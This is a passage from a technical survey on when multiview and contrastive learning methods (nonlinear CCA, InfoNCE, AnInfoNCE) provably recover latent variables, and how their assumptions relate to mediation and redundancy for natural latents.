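Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, ruled out the incomplete codes by requiring invertible encoders. They assume two views with smooth, invertible mixing functions, and mutually independent $c$, $m_1$ and $m_2$. Each encoder has a shared block with one output per latent in $c$ and a private block with one output per latent in $m_k$. The shared blocks maximise their correlation with each other under whitening, and each encoder as a whole must be differentiable and invertible. Under these conditions, both shared blocks equal $\gamma(c)$ for the same invertible function $\gamma$. If each encoder's two blocks must also be independent of each other, the private block equals an invertible function of $m_k$.

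The argument here depends on the number of outputs in each block. If the shared block discarded $c_2$, as in the parabola example, the private block would have to hold both $c_2$ and $m_k$. But it has only enough outputs for $m_k$, and no smooth invertible encoder can fit an extra latent into them. The block sizes must therefore be known, because a private block that is too large can hold part of the common factor. Lyu and colleagues choose the sizes with validation data.

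As Karakasis and Saad state the theorem, it has a gap when the common factor has two or more latents. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be Gaussian again, and let the shared block be a whitened version of

$$e^{c_1}\big(\cos 2\pi c_2,\;\sin 2\pi c_2\big),$$

which gives $c_2$ and $c_2+1$ the same code. If the private factor $m$ is a single number, the private block can be $c_2+\sigma(m)/2$, where $\sigma$ squashes $m$ smoothly into the range from 0 to 1. This determines which of the possible values of $c_2$ is right, so the whole encoder is smooth and invertible, and the shared blocks agree perfectly. But $\gamma$ is not invertible. A more elaborate private block can satisfy the independence constraint as well. The theorem on augmentation had the same difficulty with maps that overlap themselves without folding, and here too the conclusion needs an extra condition.

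In training, Lyu and colleagues replace the exact requirements with penalties. A decoder must reconstruct each view from both blocks, which pushes the encoder toward invertibility. They also train two more networks to find functions of the shared and private blocks that correlate, and train the encoder to reduce that correlation. In a 2021 test with known latents, they estimated the mutual information between each learned block and the true latents. When the private part of the views was 10 decibels stronger than the shared part, the learned shared blocks had about 2.4 units of information about the true common factor and 0.01 about the private latents. At 30 decibels, information about the common factor fell to 1.2 for one view and 1.6 for the other, while information about the private latents stayed at or below 0.11. Mutual information between continuous variables has no fixed maximum,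 so these figures are better evidence that the shared blocks contain little private information than that they capture all of the common factor.

Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2023) recovered only the common factor $c$, not the private factors, which let them make weaker assumptions. Their theorem allows any number of views. The private factors may depend on $c$ but must be independent of each other given $c$, so the kind of object in a scene may influence the phrasing of its caption. The mixing functions need not be invertible as a whole, as long as some function of each view returns $c$. These assumptions make $c$ an exact natural latent of the views, except that continuous variables can have infinite entropy.

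Their method looks for a code $\hat c$ that every view determines and that reconstructs the views as well as possible:

$$\min\;\sum_k \mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_k(\hat c)-x_k\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat c=g_k(x_k)\ \text{for every }k,$$

where the $w_k$ are decoders and $\hat c$ is whitened. Perfect agreement means that $\hat c=\psi(c)$. The best decoder returns the average view for each code, $\mathbb{E}[x_k\mid\hat c\,]$. If at least one view's average changes with $c$, a constant $\psi$ is not optimal. If the averages of all the views, taken together, are different for every value of $c$, then any $\psi$ that merges two values has to reconstruct both with the same compromise, and the error rises. The optimal $\psi$ is therefore invertible.

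The condition on averages can fail even when each view determines the common factor. Suppose $c$ lies between 1 and 2, and each view is $c$ or $-c$ depending on its own private coin toss. The absolute value of a view gives $c$ exactly, but the average view is zero for every $c$. A code that holds $c$ therefore reconstructs the views no better than a constant does, so the objective does not reward learning $c$.

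When each code must reconstruct its own view, private details leak into the code because they reduce the error. In practice, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos reconstruct each view from the codes of the other views. Those views contain no information about $m_k$ beyond what $c$ provides, so storing private details has no benefit. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos also replace the exact agreement constraint with a penalty, so the theorem does not strictly cover the problem they solve.

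Both theorems assume unlimited data. Karakasis and Saad report that neither paper shows that encoders learned from a finite sample converge to the common factor. The closest result they know of is a bound by Lyu and colleagues on how much the shared code can depend on the private factor when the encoders have limited complexity.

### How noise makes a simpler recovery possible

In both theorems the recovered code may be a complicated function of $c$. Han, Matthes and Shen (2025), in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors*, obtain a much simpler relation, but from different assumptions. Each view is an injective function of its own vector of latents, $x_k=f_k(u_k)$. The vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ have the same number of latents $d\ge2$ and are jointly Gaussian and correlated, but never equal. One can always choose coordinates so that coordinate $i$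 of the first vector correlates only with coordinate $i$ of the second. Call these correlations $\rho_1\ge\dots\ge\rho_d$. They must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and they must satisfy

$$\rho_d>\rho_1^2,$$

which Han and colleagues call first-order canonical dominance. Encoders with $d$ outputs that maximise the whitened correlation then recover each $u_k$ up to an invertible linear map and a shift.

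The reason is a property of Gaussian pairs. If $z$ and $z'$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$, then $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and the same function of $z'$ have correlation $\rho^2$, the corresponding cubic functions have correlation $\rho^3$, and so on. The correlation for a product of functions of different coordinates is the product of their correlations. The best encoder with $d$ outputs uses the $d$ functions with the highest correlations. Suppose $d=2$ and the two coordinates have correlations 0.9 and 0.7. The quadratic function of the first coordinate has correlation 0.81, so the encoder uses it instead of the second coordinate. If the second coordinate's correlation is 0.85, the encoder uses both coordinates.

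If the views share a factor exactly, the same calculation gives $\rho=1$. Every power of 1 is 1, so linear and nonlinear functions of the factor are equally correlated across the views, which is why the parabola code could replace $c_2$. With noise, the linear functions have higher correlations than the nonlinear ones, but only when the latents are about equally noisy. If the largest correlation is 0.99, the smallest must exceed $0.99^2\approx0.98$.

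Han and colleagues also prove that the learned encoders converge to the ideal ones as the sample grows. The proof assumes that sample covariances converge to the true ones uniformly over all the encoders considered. This excludes the equilateral triangle and similar constructions, whose sample covariances never match the true ones, so the proof assumes an answer to the question that the triangle raised.

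They tested several methods on synthetic data with ten latents per view and on *3DIdent*, a dataset of rendered teapots, with seven latents. For *3DIdent*, one view was a colour picture and the other a grey one. The table gives the share of the latents' variance that a linear function of the code explains, for the first and second views. The synthetic figures are for Gaussian latents.

| Method | Synthetic data | *3DIdent* |
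|---|---|---|
| Deep CCA | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| W-MSE, which whitens the codes and minimises their distance | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| The method of Karakasis and Sidiropoulos | 0.91, 0.82 | 0.89, 0.80 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| VICReg | 0.15, 0.13 | 0.22, 0.24 |

Exact whitening does very well here, and VICReg's variance floor does badly. The comparison is a little unfair to Karakasis and Sidiropoulos. No view determines the shared part of these data, so their theorem doesn't apply. Even where it does apply, it guarantees only an invertible function of the common factor, which need not be linear.

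Barlow Twins may perform worse because its whitening is weaker. Karakasis and Saad observe that its loss penalises correlations between different outputs of opposite encoders, but not between outputs of the same encoder. This amounts to proper whitening only when the two encoders' outputs agree exactly, which is impossible with noisy latents.

### What three or more views have in common

The subspace theorem of Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA*, extends this analysis to more views, and to latents that only some of the views contain. Each view is a smooth invertible function of a noisy mixture,

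$$x_k=f_k(u_k),\qquad u_k=A_k c+\varepsilon_k,$$

where $c$ and the noise $\varepsilon_k$ are independent standard Gaussians and $A_k$ is an unknown matrix. Nobody can recover $A_k$ itself, for the same reason as in linear ICA with Gaussian sources. The target is instead a subspace, the set of directions in $u_k$ that correlate with the other views.

Suppose that $c$ has three latents, that $u_1$ and $u_3$ contain $c_1$ and $c_2$, and that $u_2$ contains $c_1$ and $c_3$, each with its own noise. View 1 correlates with view 3 in a two-dimensional subspace and with view 2 only in the direction of $c_1$. The common directions are the intersection of these pairwise subspaces, here $c_1$ alone. Han and colleagues find the intersection by averaging the projections onto the subspaces and keeping the directions that the average leaves at full length. In the example, the average keeps $c_1$ in full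 and halves $c_2$.

For two views, Han and colleagues prove that encoders maximising the whitened correlation recover the correlated directions of $u_k$ up to a rotation, after rescaling to unit variance. This requires first-order dominance among the non-zero correlations, and at least as many outputs as correlated directions. For three or more views, the encoders maximise the sum of the correlations over all pairs. The theorem for this case assumes infinitely many outputs, and shows that some linear readout of the code returns the directions common to all the views. This is a weak conclusion, because such a code contains practically every function of the correlated directions, including the linear ones. The finite version is stronger, since dominance puts the linear functions first, and they state that it follows in the same way as for two views.

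They also bound the error from a finite sample. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples and to the gap between the weakest linear correlation and the strongest nonlinear one, so halving the gap requires four times as many samples to keep the same bound. It assumes ideal encoders fixed in advance, with only their covariances estimated from data, so it does not address the trivial solutions that flexible encoders can find during training.

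In tests with three views, Han and colleagues measured the angle between the learned subspace and the true one, where 0 degrees is perfect and 90 degrees means that a direction is missing. On synthetic data with five latents per view, the average angle was about 5 degrees for multi-view CCA, InfoNCE and W-MSE, and 32 to 34 degrees for Barlow Twins. On *3DIdent* with eleven latents, the angle was 7.8 degrees for multi-view CCA, about 8 for InfoNCE and W-MSE, and about 35 for Barlow Twins. When they varied the correlations, the largest angle stayed high while the data violated the dominance condition and dropped sharply once the data satisfied it. This is good evidence that the condition matters in practice.

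The tests provide less evidence about the intersection because the synthetic matrices are generated with the same shared latents in every view. They therefore do not show that the method discards a latent found in only two of the three views, which is the theorem's main novelty.

### When no single view determines the common factor

Even perfect recovery in this model returns $u_k$, or some of its directions, rather than $c$. In the example, the code for view 1 contains $c_1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has the same variance as $c_1$, so the best estimate of $c_1$ from that view explains half of the variance of $c_1$. The theorems of Lyu and colleagues and of Karakasis and Sidiropoulos avoid this problem by assuming that each view determines $c$. No theorem in this section recovers a common factor that the views determine only jointly or only approximately.

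Recovering the common factor $c$ is difficult even when the views are two Gaussian numbers with a correlation of 0.64. Each could be $0.8c$ plus independent noise, or the first could be $c$ itself and the second $0.64c$ plus noise. Both models make the views independent given $c$ and fit the data exactly, so the data cannot show how noisy each view is.

A third view settles this in the linear case. If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the correlations of the three views with $c$, the correlation between views $i$ and $j$ is $a_ia_j$, and

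$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3}}.$$

Three pairwise correlations of 0.64 therefore give $a_k=0.8$ for every view, up to a common sign. But $c$ itself remains uncertain, because one view explains 64% of its variance and all three together explain 84%, and no encoder of the three views can explain more.

With nonlinear mixing, several methods, including deep variational CCA, assume only that the views are independent given $c$, and fit a generative model by maximising the likelihood of the data. As Karakasis and Saad explain, the likelihood depends on $c$ only through the distribution of the views. Two models that fit equally well may therefore use very different latents, anywhere from the least informative mediator to a copy of all the views. Wyner's common information is defined by the least informative mediator, but these methods do not minimise the information that $c$ carries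 about the views.

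## Contrastive recovery when no latent is exactly shared

Most of the theorems so far assume that some latents keep exactly the same value in both views. In the Gaussian model of Han and colleagues, no latent is exactly shared, and the encoders recover each view's latents by maximising correlation. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved a similar recovery result for InfoNCE earlier, in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. They let every latent change between the views and assume instead that the changes follow a distribution of known form.

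### A partner from the neighbourhood

InfoNCE encoders usually scale their outputs to length one, so Zimmermann and colleagues also place the true latents on a sphere. The latent vector $z$ is a point on the unit sphere in $N$ dimensions, and every point is equally likely. Its partner $\tilde z$ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a Gaussian bell curve, centred on $z$:

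$$p(\tilde z\mid z)=\frac{e^{\kappa\,\tilde z\cdot z}}{C_p}.$$

The constant $C_p$ makes the density integrate to one, and a larger $\kappa$ concentrates $\tilde z$ more tightly around $z$. The same injective mixing function $f$ produces both views, $x_1=f(z)$ and $x_2=f(\tilde z)$.

With $N=2$ the sphere is a circle, and the latent could be a hue on a colour wheel. At $\kappa=2$, a partner with the same hue is $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as one a quarter-turn away, which is 7.4 times as likely as one with the opposite hue.

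Now let $g$ be a differentiable encoder that minimises InfoNCE with an unlimited number of negatives, and write $h=g\circ f$ for the map from true latents to learned ones. The theorem states that

$$h(z)=r\,A z,$$

where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and $r$ is a constant. On the colour wheel, the code may start at any hue and run in either direction, but it has to keep the spacing between hues. That is a much tighter result than block-identifiability, which allows any invertible function.

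### From the loss to a rotation

The proof starts from the limit that Wang and Isola found for InfoNCE, an alignment term plus a uniformity term. When the latents are uniform, the average over negatives in the uniformity term is an integral over the sphere, $C_h(z)=\int e^{h(z')\cdot h(z)/\tau}dz'$, divided by the sphere's area. The two terms then combine, up to a constant, into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_h(\tilde z\mid z)\big],\qquad q_h(\tilde z\mid z)=\frac{e^{h(\tilde z)\cdot h(z)/\tau}}{C_h(z)}.$$

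This is the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the distribution $q_h$ that the encoder implies, and it is lowest when the two are equal. They can be equal here because $q_h$ has the same form as the von Mises–Fisher density, and the true inverse of $f$, suitably scaled, achieves this. Every minimiser must therefore make them equal too.

Equality of the two densities gives

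$$h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)=\tau\kappa\; z\cdot\tilde z,$$

so the encoder preserves dot products up to a constant, and with them all distances. Suppose instead that a code for hue placed two hues 60 degrees apart when they are really a quarter-turn apart. At $\kappa=2$ it would overstate the chance of their occurring together by a factor of about 2.7, and the loss would be higher.

It remains to show that a map that preserves dot products is linear. Take perpendicular unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_N$. Their images are perpendicular too, and $h(z)\cdot h(e_i)=r^2z_i$ with $r=\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, so

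$$h(z)=\sum_i z_i\,h(e_i),$$

which is linear in $z$. Zimmermann and colleagues assume a differentiable map at this step. Zaliaduonis and colleagues have since proved the result without that assumption, for maps that preserve distances between almost all pairs of points.

### The whole latent of one view

The encoder recovers each view's whole latent vector, $z$ from the first and $\tilde z$ from the second. The theorem doesn't separate what the views share from what they don't. The codes of the two views differ, and neither view determines the other's code.

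A test in the 2021 paper shows how little this recovery depends on sharing. With ten-dimensional latents and $\kappa = 1$, the average dot product between $z$ and $\tilde z$ is about 0.1, so the partner's latent predicts only about 1% of the variance of $z$. A linear function of the code still explained 99.4% of the variance of the true latents. Training uses the pairs to learn the geometry of the latent space, which only requires that nearby latents occur together a little more often than distant ones.

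### Boxes, and the recovery of single latents

Few real quantities lie on a sphere. A second theorem lets the latents be uniform in any convex region, such as a box, with

$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{-\delta(z,\tilde z)},$$

where $\delta$ is a distance derived from a norm. If the loss uses $-\delta$ in place of the dot product, its minimisers recover the latents up to an invertible linear map and a shift.

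Some distances let the encoder recover the individual latents. Let $\delta$ be the sum of the absolute differences in each latent, so that changes follow a Laplace distribution. A step of length 1 that changes only the height of a mug has $\delta=1$, while a step of the same length that changes height and width equally has $\delta=\sqrt2$. The second kind of step is rarer, so we can tell the axes from these frequencies, and a code that mixed height with width would get them wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that for this distance, and for others built from powers $\alpha\ge1$ of the differences, the encoder recovers the individual latents up to order, sign and scale, except when $\alpha=2$. That is the Gaussian case, where steps of the same length are equally likely in every direction.

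The loss must use the same distance as the data. Karakasis and Saad conclude that a contrastive objective identifies only the generative model it was built for.

### Tests with the right and the wrong assumptions

Recovery held up better than that in the 2021 experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, which used ten latents and a random network with three hidden layers as the mixing function. When they drew partners from a Laplace or Gaussian distribution on the sphere but kept the von Mises–Fisher loss, a linear regression still explained 99.9% of the variance. When the latents were not uniform, it explained at least 98%. The mixing was fairly mild, though, since a linear function of the raw observations already explained over 60%. Recovery also fell sharply once the latents were more concentrated overall than the partners were around a single latent, because the true partner is then hard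 to tell apart from the other candidates.

Recovery of single latents was more fragile. When the encoder's outputs were unbounded and either the true or the assumed distribution was Gaussian, the MCC was only 0.44 to 0.60. With bounded outputs it was 0.99 or higher, probably because the sides of the bounding box show where the axes are.

For a harder test, they built *3DIdent*, the dataset of rendered teapots that *Causal3DIdent* later extended. It has ten latents, sampled uniformly from a box, and contains 250,000 images plus a separate test set of 25,000. To pair an image with another, they sampled latents for the partner and used the rendered image whose latents were closest to these. A linear function of the raw pixels explains only 5% of the variance in the latents.

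| How partners arise | Space of the code | Distribution the loss assumes | $R^2$ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Box | Gaussian | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian | Unbounded | Gaussian | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Laplace | Box | Gaussian | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian | Sphere | von Mises–Fisher | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Image augmentation | Sphere | von Mises–Fisher | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A network trained on the true latents reached an $R^2$ of 0.99, so the first three rows are close to the best possible. But in the last row, which resembles ordinary contrastive training, the code explains less than half of the variance. Part of the drop comes from mapping a box-shaped latent space onto a sphere. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the rest to augmentation, which produces partners whose distribution is far from the assumed one.

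They also tried *KITTI Masks*, a set of pedestrian outlines from driving videos, using neighbouring frames as the two views. Most latents hardly change between frames while a few change a lot, so a Laplace distribution fits the changes better than a Gaussian. For frames 0.05 seconds apart, the Laplace loss gave an MCC of 0.77 and the Gaussian loss 0.58. The choice of loss can therefore matter a good deal for real motion, though it made little difference on the teapots.

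### Independent sources behind two noisy views

Two years earlier, Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, studied noisy views without assuming a particular form for the noise. One of their motivating examples was recordings of several people's brains responding to the same stimulus. Each person's response deviates from a common response, and each recording mixes that person's response in its own way.

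In their model the common factor consists of $D$ independent sources $c_1,\dots,c_D$. Noise changes each source separately, so that view $k$ contains $u_{k,i}$, a noisy version of $c_i$, and an invertible function then mixes these into $x_k=f_k(u_k)$. Since the sources and the noise are all independent, the log-ratio that a contrastive learner estimates splits into one term per source:

$$\log\frac{p(x_1,x_2)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)}=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\phi_i(u_{1,i},u_{2,i}).$$

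The mixing functions cancel in the ratio, because each change of variables multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Gresele and colleagues then train a classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, and restrict its score to a sum of the same form, $\sum_i\psi_i(g_{1,i}(x_1),g_{2,i}(x_2))$. Under a condition they call sufficiently distinct views, the score can match the true ratio only if each output is an invertible function of one noisy source.

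The condition concerns the first and second derivatives, for every source, of the log-density of one view's noisy sources given the other's. With $D$ sources, these derivatives form a list of $2D$ numbers, and there must be $2D$ settings at which the lists are linearly independent. If the sources and the noise are all Gaussian, the second derivatives are constant, so the lists span at most $D+1$ dimensions and the condition fails with two or more sources.

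Noise is necessary here. If both views were exact functions of the sources, $x_2$ would be a function of $x_1$ and add no information, leaving nonlinear ICA from a single view, which has no unique solution. With noise in both views, Gresele and colleagues recover $u_1$ from the first view and $u_2$ from the second, with matching coordinates. As in the theorem on the sphere, these contain everything in each view, including the noise. They recover the sources $c$ themselves only when one view is noiseless, when the noise in one view shrinks to zero, or when there are infinitely many views with independent additive noise that can be averaged away. The last case requires further conditions and recovers the sources up to scale and shift.

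### One form for four losses

Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, drop the requirement that the latents be uniform. Their model is

$$p(\tilde z\mid z)=\frac{Q(\tilde z)}{Z(z)}\,e^{-d(z,\tilde z)},$$

where $Q$ may be any positive function, $Z$ normalises the density, and $d$ is a distance of known form. The latents may have any distribution whose support is connected, and need not be independent given the partner.

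Dividing $p(\tilde z\mid z)$ by $p(\tilde z)$ gives the ratio that InfoNCE learns. Its logarithm is $-d(z,\tilde z)+\log Q(\tilde z)-\log p(\tilde z)$ plus a term that depends only on $z$ and does not affect the InfoNCE loss. A score based on distance alone can therefore be correct only if $Q=p$. Matthes and colleagues add a small network that learns the missing term from the code. They prove that, with this network, InfoNCE and three other contrastive losses recover the latents up to a linear map and a shift. If $d$ is a sum of powers of the coordinate differences, with an exponent other than 2, the individual latents are recovered up to order, sign and scale.

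The correlated Gaussian views of Han and colleagues fit this form. For two standard Gaussian latents with correlation $\rho$,

$$d(z,\tilde z)=\frac{\rho\,(z-\tilde z)^2}{2(1-\rho^2)},\qquad Q(\tilde z)=e^{-\tilde z^2/(2(1+\rho))}.$$

Here $Q$ is wider than the Gaussian density $p$, so InfoNCE with a plain squared distance assumes the wrong model.

In tests from 2023 with ten latents, the MCC ranged from 0.82 to above 0.99 and was mostly over 0.96, even for latents confined to a hollow ball or to a grid of separate cubes. The spectral contrastive loss was usually the weakest of the four losses. These tests used the correct $d$, which is unknown for photographs.

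*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) also uses the proof on the sphere, for robotics-style prediction with world models (networks that predict how a scene will change). It first identifies the task-relevant latents as a block, then applies the cross-entropy limit of InfoNCE to reduce the remaining ambiguity to a linear map and a shift.

### When some latents change more than others

All the latents in the theorem on the sphere change by the same amount on average. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that no real augmentation behaves like this. A tight crop changes an object's position and size drastically, a blur changes sharpness moderately, and neither changes what kind of object it is. They replace the single $\kappa$ with one concentration per latent:

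$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{-(\tilde z-z)^\top\Lambda(\tilde z-z)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Equal entries give back the von Mises–Fisher case. Very large entries for some latents and small ones for the rest approximate the content and style model.

Their loss, AnInfoNCE, replaces the dot product with the negative of the same weighted squared distance and learns the weights $\hat\Lambda$ along with the encoder. In effect, the codes lie on an ellipsoid instead of a sphere. They prove that the minimisers recover all the latents up to rotations within groups that have equal weight. If every latent changes by a different amount, each group has one member, so the minimisers recover each latent up to sign. The learned weights also rank the latents by how steady they are across views, which is the closest these theorems come to separating shared latents from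 unshared ones.

Rusak and colleagues tested this with ten latents, five of which changed less than the others. AnInfoNCE recovered all ten almost perfectly, while ordinary InfoNCE lost the five that changed more, with an $R^2$ near zero. The robustness that Zimmermann and colleagues had reported therefore held only for mismatches that affect all latents equally. In another test, a generative network trained on handwritten digits turned ten latents into images, and each latent had its own concentration, between 5 and 50. AnInfoNCE explained 99.7% of the variance and InfoNCE explained 77.4%.

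### What better recovery costs on photographs

Nobody knows the true latents of photographs, so Rusak and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier to detect from the code which augmentations had been applied to an image. This is possible only if the code retains the latents that those augmentations change. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows results for the layer engineers normally use, which is the one before the projector.

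| Dataset | Loss | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

The new loss retains more information about the augmentations but does worse at classification. This trade-off is much less favourable after the projector, which is where the theorem applies. On ImageNet, accuracy at predicting augmentations there rose only from 53.0% to 57.1%, while classification accuracy fell from 57.7% to 26.7%.

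To find the cause, they kept the network and the digits and changed only how they made the views. When they made views by changing the generative network's latents, AnInfoNCE recovered the latents perfectly and classification didn't suffer. With ordinary augmentations, AnInfoNCE's $R^2$ was 0.44, against 0.34 for InfoNCE, and class accuracy fell from 97% to 94%. They also plotted augmented digits in the latent space and found that partners do not follow the assumed bell shape and sometimes form two separate clusters.

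The results on *Causal3DIdent* were similar. When Rusak and colleagues changed hues directly, a flexible regression on the AnInfoNCE code explained 0.85 of the variance of the latents, against 0.36 for InfoNCE, and object classification from either code was perfect. With colour distortion alone, AnInfoNCE was better on both measures. The trade-off appeared only when they combined augmentations, and they suspect that one diagonal matrix cannot describe several augmentations at once. But training on CIFAR-10 with colour distortion alone lowers accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6%, so the combination is needed in practice.

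### One fixed latent is enough to break the recovery

What happens as the steadiest latent becomes exactly constant? Zaliaduonis and colleagues study that limit. Split the latent vector on the sphere into a part $u$ that stays fixed in each pair and a part $v$ that varies, and consider the encoder

$$h_\lambda(u,v)=\frac{(u,\lambda v)}{\lVert(u,\lambda v)\rVert},$$

with $\lambda$ slightly below 1. Partners share $u$, so shrinking $v$ brings their codes closer, and the gain in alignment is proportional to the shrinkage. The cost in uniformity is proportional only to its square, because the evenly spread code is already at the optimum. Shrinking $v$ by 1% therefore gains something of order 0.01 and loses something of order 0.0001, and the distorted code beats every rotation.

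A flexible encoder can discard $v$ and wind $u$ around the whole sphere, like thread covering a ball. This makes both alignment and uniformity nearly perfect. The code then contains $u$, but in a form that no linear readout can use.

Their experiments from 2026 are consistent with this. The latents were points on a sphere in three dimensions, and the encoder was a generic network. When all the latents varied, the linear $R^2$ was at least 0.99 for each of five mixing functions. When the first coordinate stayed fixed in every pair, the $R^2$ dropped to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the functions and to 0.72 for the fifth. A code that kept the fixed coordinate and discarded the rest would have had an $R^2$ of about one third. Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoided this drop in their synthetic test by giving the encoder exactly as many outputs as there were content latents.

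With the corrected loss, the $R^2$ was between 0.60 and 0.65 for all five mixing functions. This was a large gain for the first four, but for the fifth it fell from 0.72 to 0.62. Encoders built to mirror the inverse of the mixing function scored 0.88 or more with the ordinary loss, but building one requires already knowing how the latents produce the observations.

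## Which theorem assumptions amount to mediation or redundancy

The theorems in the last four sections use different models and losses, but each can be checked against the two conditions for a natural latent. Redundancy requires every view to determine the recovered latent, and mediation requires the views to be independent given that latent. If a theorem's assumptions imply both, the latent it recovers is natural, and the translation result of Wentworth and Lorell applies to that latent. Most of the theorems on exactly shared latents assume redundancy in some form, but fewer assume mediation.

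### Content as the largest redundant latent

In the augmentation model the two views are $x=f(c,s)$ and $\tilde x=f(c,\tilde s)$. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that $f$ is invertible, so one can undo it and read off the first $n_c$ coordinates:

$$c=f^{-1}(x)_{1:n_c}=f^{-1}(\tilde x)_{1:n_c}.$$

Each view therefore determines the content exactly, and redundancy follows from the model without any further assumption.

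Many other latents are redundant too, such as the mug's height alone or a constant, but content determines all of them. Suppose some latent $W$ satisfies $W=u(x)=v(\tilde x)$ with probability 1, where $u$ and $v$ are smooth. Write $a=u\circ f$ and $b=v\circ f$, so that $a(c,s)=b(c,\tilde s)$ for every pair that can occur. The theorem assumes that the new style can be arbitrarily close to the old one, so $a(c,s)=b(c,s)$ by continuity. Therefore $a$ takes the same value in both views of every pair. The argument that rules out brightness in von Kügelgen and colleagues' proof then shows that $a$ cannot depend on style, so $W$ is a function of $c$.

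This makes the content the largest redundant latent, or in older terms the Gács–Körner common part, at least among smooth functions. "Largest" has to mean that the content determines the other redundant latents, because continuous latents have infinite entropy and can't be ranked by it.

The conclusion that the code excludes style does not depend on the restriction to smooth functions. The density of the new style is positive at the old value and smooth in both, so it is positive for all pairs of styles within a small neighbourhood. $W$ must therefore have the same value at almost all styles in that neighbourhood, however irregular $u$ and $v$ are. Overlapping neighbourhoods extend this to the whole range of styles. Sharp corners in an encoder can make it lose content, as in the code $\lvert 2c-1\rvert$, but they cannot make a perfectly agreeing code contain style.

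In the loss for ordinary encoders, the agreement term makes the code redundant and the entropy term pushes it towards the largest redundant latent. Gács and Körner maximised the entropy of $W$ directly, which is impossible for continuous latents, so each theorem uses a substitute. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use the differential entropy of a code confined to a cube. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos use the error in reconstructing the views, as Karakasis and Saad point out. Under either substitute, the full content and a part of it can score equally well, as in the earlier examples of the code $\lvert 2c-1\rvert$ and of the views $c$ and $-c$.

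If content also mediated between the views, the theorem on mediators and redundant latents would give the same conclusion in a few lines. Mediation would require the two views' styles to be independent given the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the possible pairs link all the styles together. Suppose that brightness has three levels, dim, medium and bright, and that the software moves it by at most one level. A dim picture never has a bright partner, so the two brightnesses are dependent even when we know the content. But dim can pair with medium, and medium with bright, so a label that always agrees across the views must be the same for all three levels.

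### Mediation and the two styles

Once we know the content, a picture and its style determine each other, so the mediation error of the content is

$$I(x;\tilde x\mid c)=I(s;\tilde s\mid c).$$

It is zero exactly when the two styles are independent given the content. Style can still depend on content. For example, hares can be mostly brown, as long as knowing that the first picture shows an unusually pale hare gives no further information about the hare in the second.

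The theorem does not require the two views' styles to be independent given the content, and the causal reading of augmentation makes this unlikely. In that reading, augmentation changes the mechanism that produces the style but keeps its random source $u_s$. Both styles then depend on the same $u_s$, so they are usually dependent given the content unless the new mechanism ignores $u_s$. In their synthetic tests, von Kügelgen and colleagues drew each changed style from a Gaussian centred on its old value. If that Gaussian has the same variance as the latent itself, the views share half a bit per style latent in addition to the content, or 2.5 bits for five independent latents.

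Mediation fails much more badly when a style latent sometimes stays exactly the same, as each did a quarter of the time in three of the four synthetic settings. Two views that agree exactly on a continuous number share infinitely many bits, so even a one-quarter chance of exact agreement makes $I(s;\tilde s\mid c)$ infinite. Rounding the latent makes the shared information finite, but it still grows with precision. If a hue has 256 equally likely levels, and the software redraws it independently with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves it alone, the two hues share about 1.2 bits. With 65,536 levels they share about 3.2 bits, and each further bit of precision adds about a quarter of a bit.

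Training normally uses two augmented copies rather than an original and a copy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that their theory also covers this case. If the software draws the two augmentations independently, the original image mediates exactly between the copies. But neither copy determines the original, because each has lost some of its style, so the original is not redundant. The content is redundant but usually doesn't mediate.

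An exact natural latent therefore exists in the augmentation model only if the styles are independent given the content. A natural latent is always the largest redundant latent, so here it would have to be the content, up to an invertible recoding, and the content would have to mediate between the views.

The theorems on several modalities have the same gap to different degrees. In the model of Daunhawer and colleagues, the modality-specific latents are independent of everything else, so they cause no mediation error. Only the style $s$, which both modalities contain in different versions, can cause it. If a model has no such style, the content is an exact natural latent.

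Yao and colleagues allow any causal relations between the latents, including latents that the views do not share. For example, if an X-ray shows only a fracture, a blood sample shows only an infection, and fractures make infections more likely, then the two tests are dependent even though no latent appears in both. The shared block is empty, so it cannot mediate this dependence, and the pair has no exact natural latent. The theorem still holds because it recovers only what both views contain.

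### Theorems that assume both conditions

Lyu and colleagues, and Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, assume that each view determines the common factor and that the views are independent given it. Karakasis and Saad prove that, in these models, the two conditions determine the common factor up to an invertible map. Like the theorem on mediators, their proof shows that the common factor determines any other latent that meets both conditions. Swapping the two latents gives the converse.

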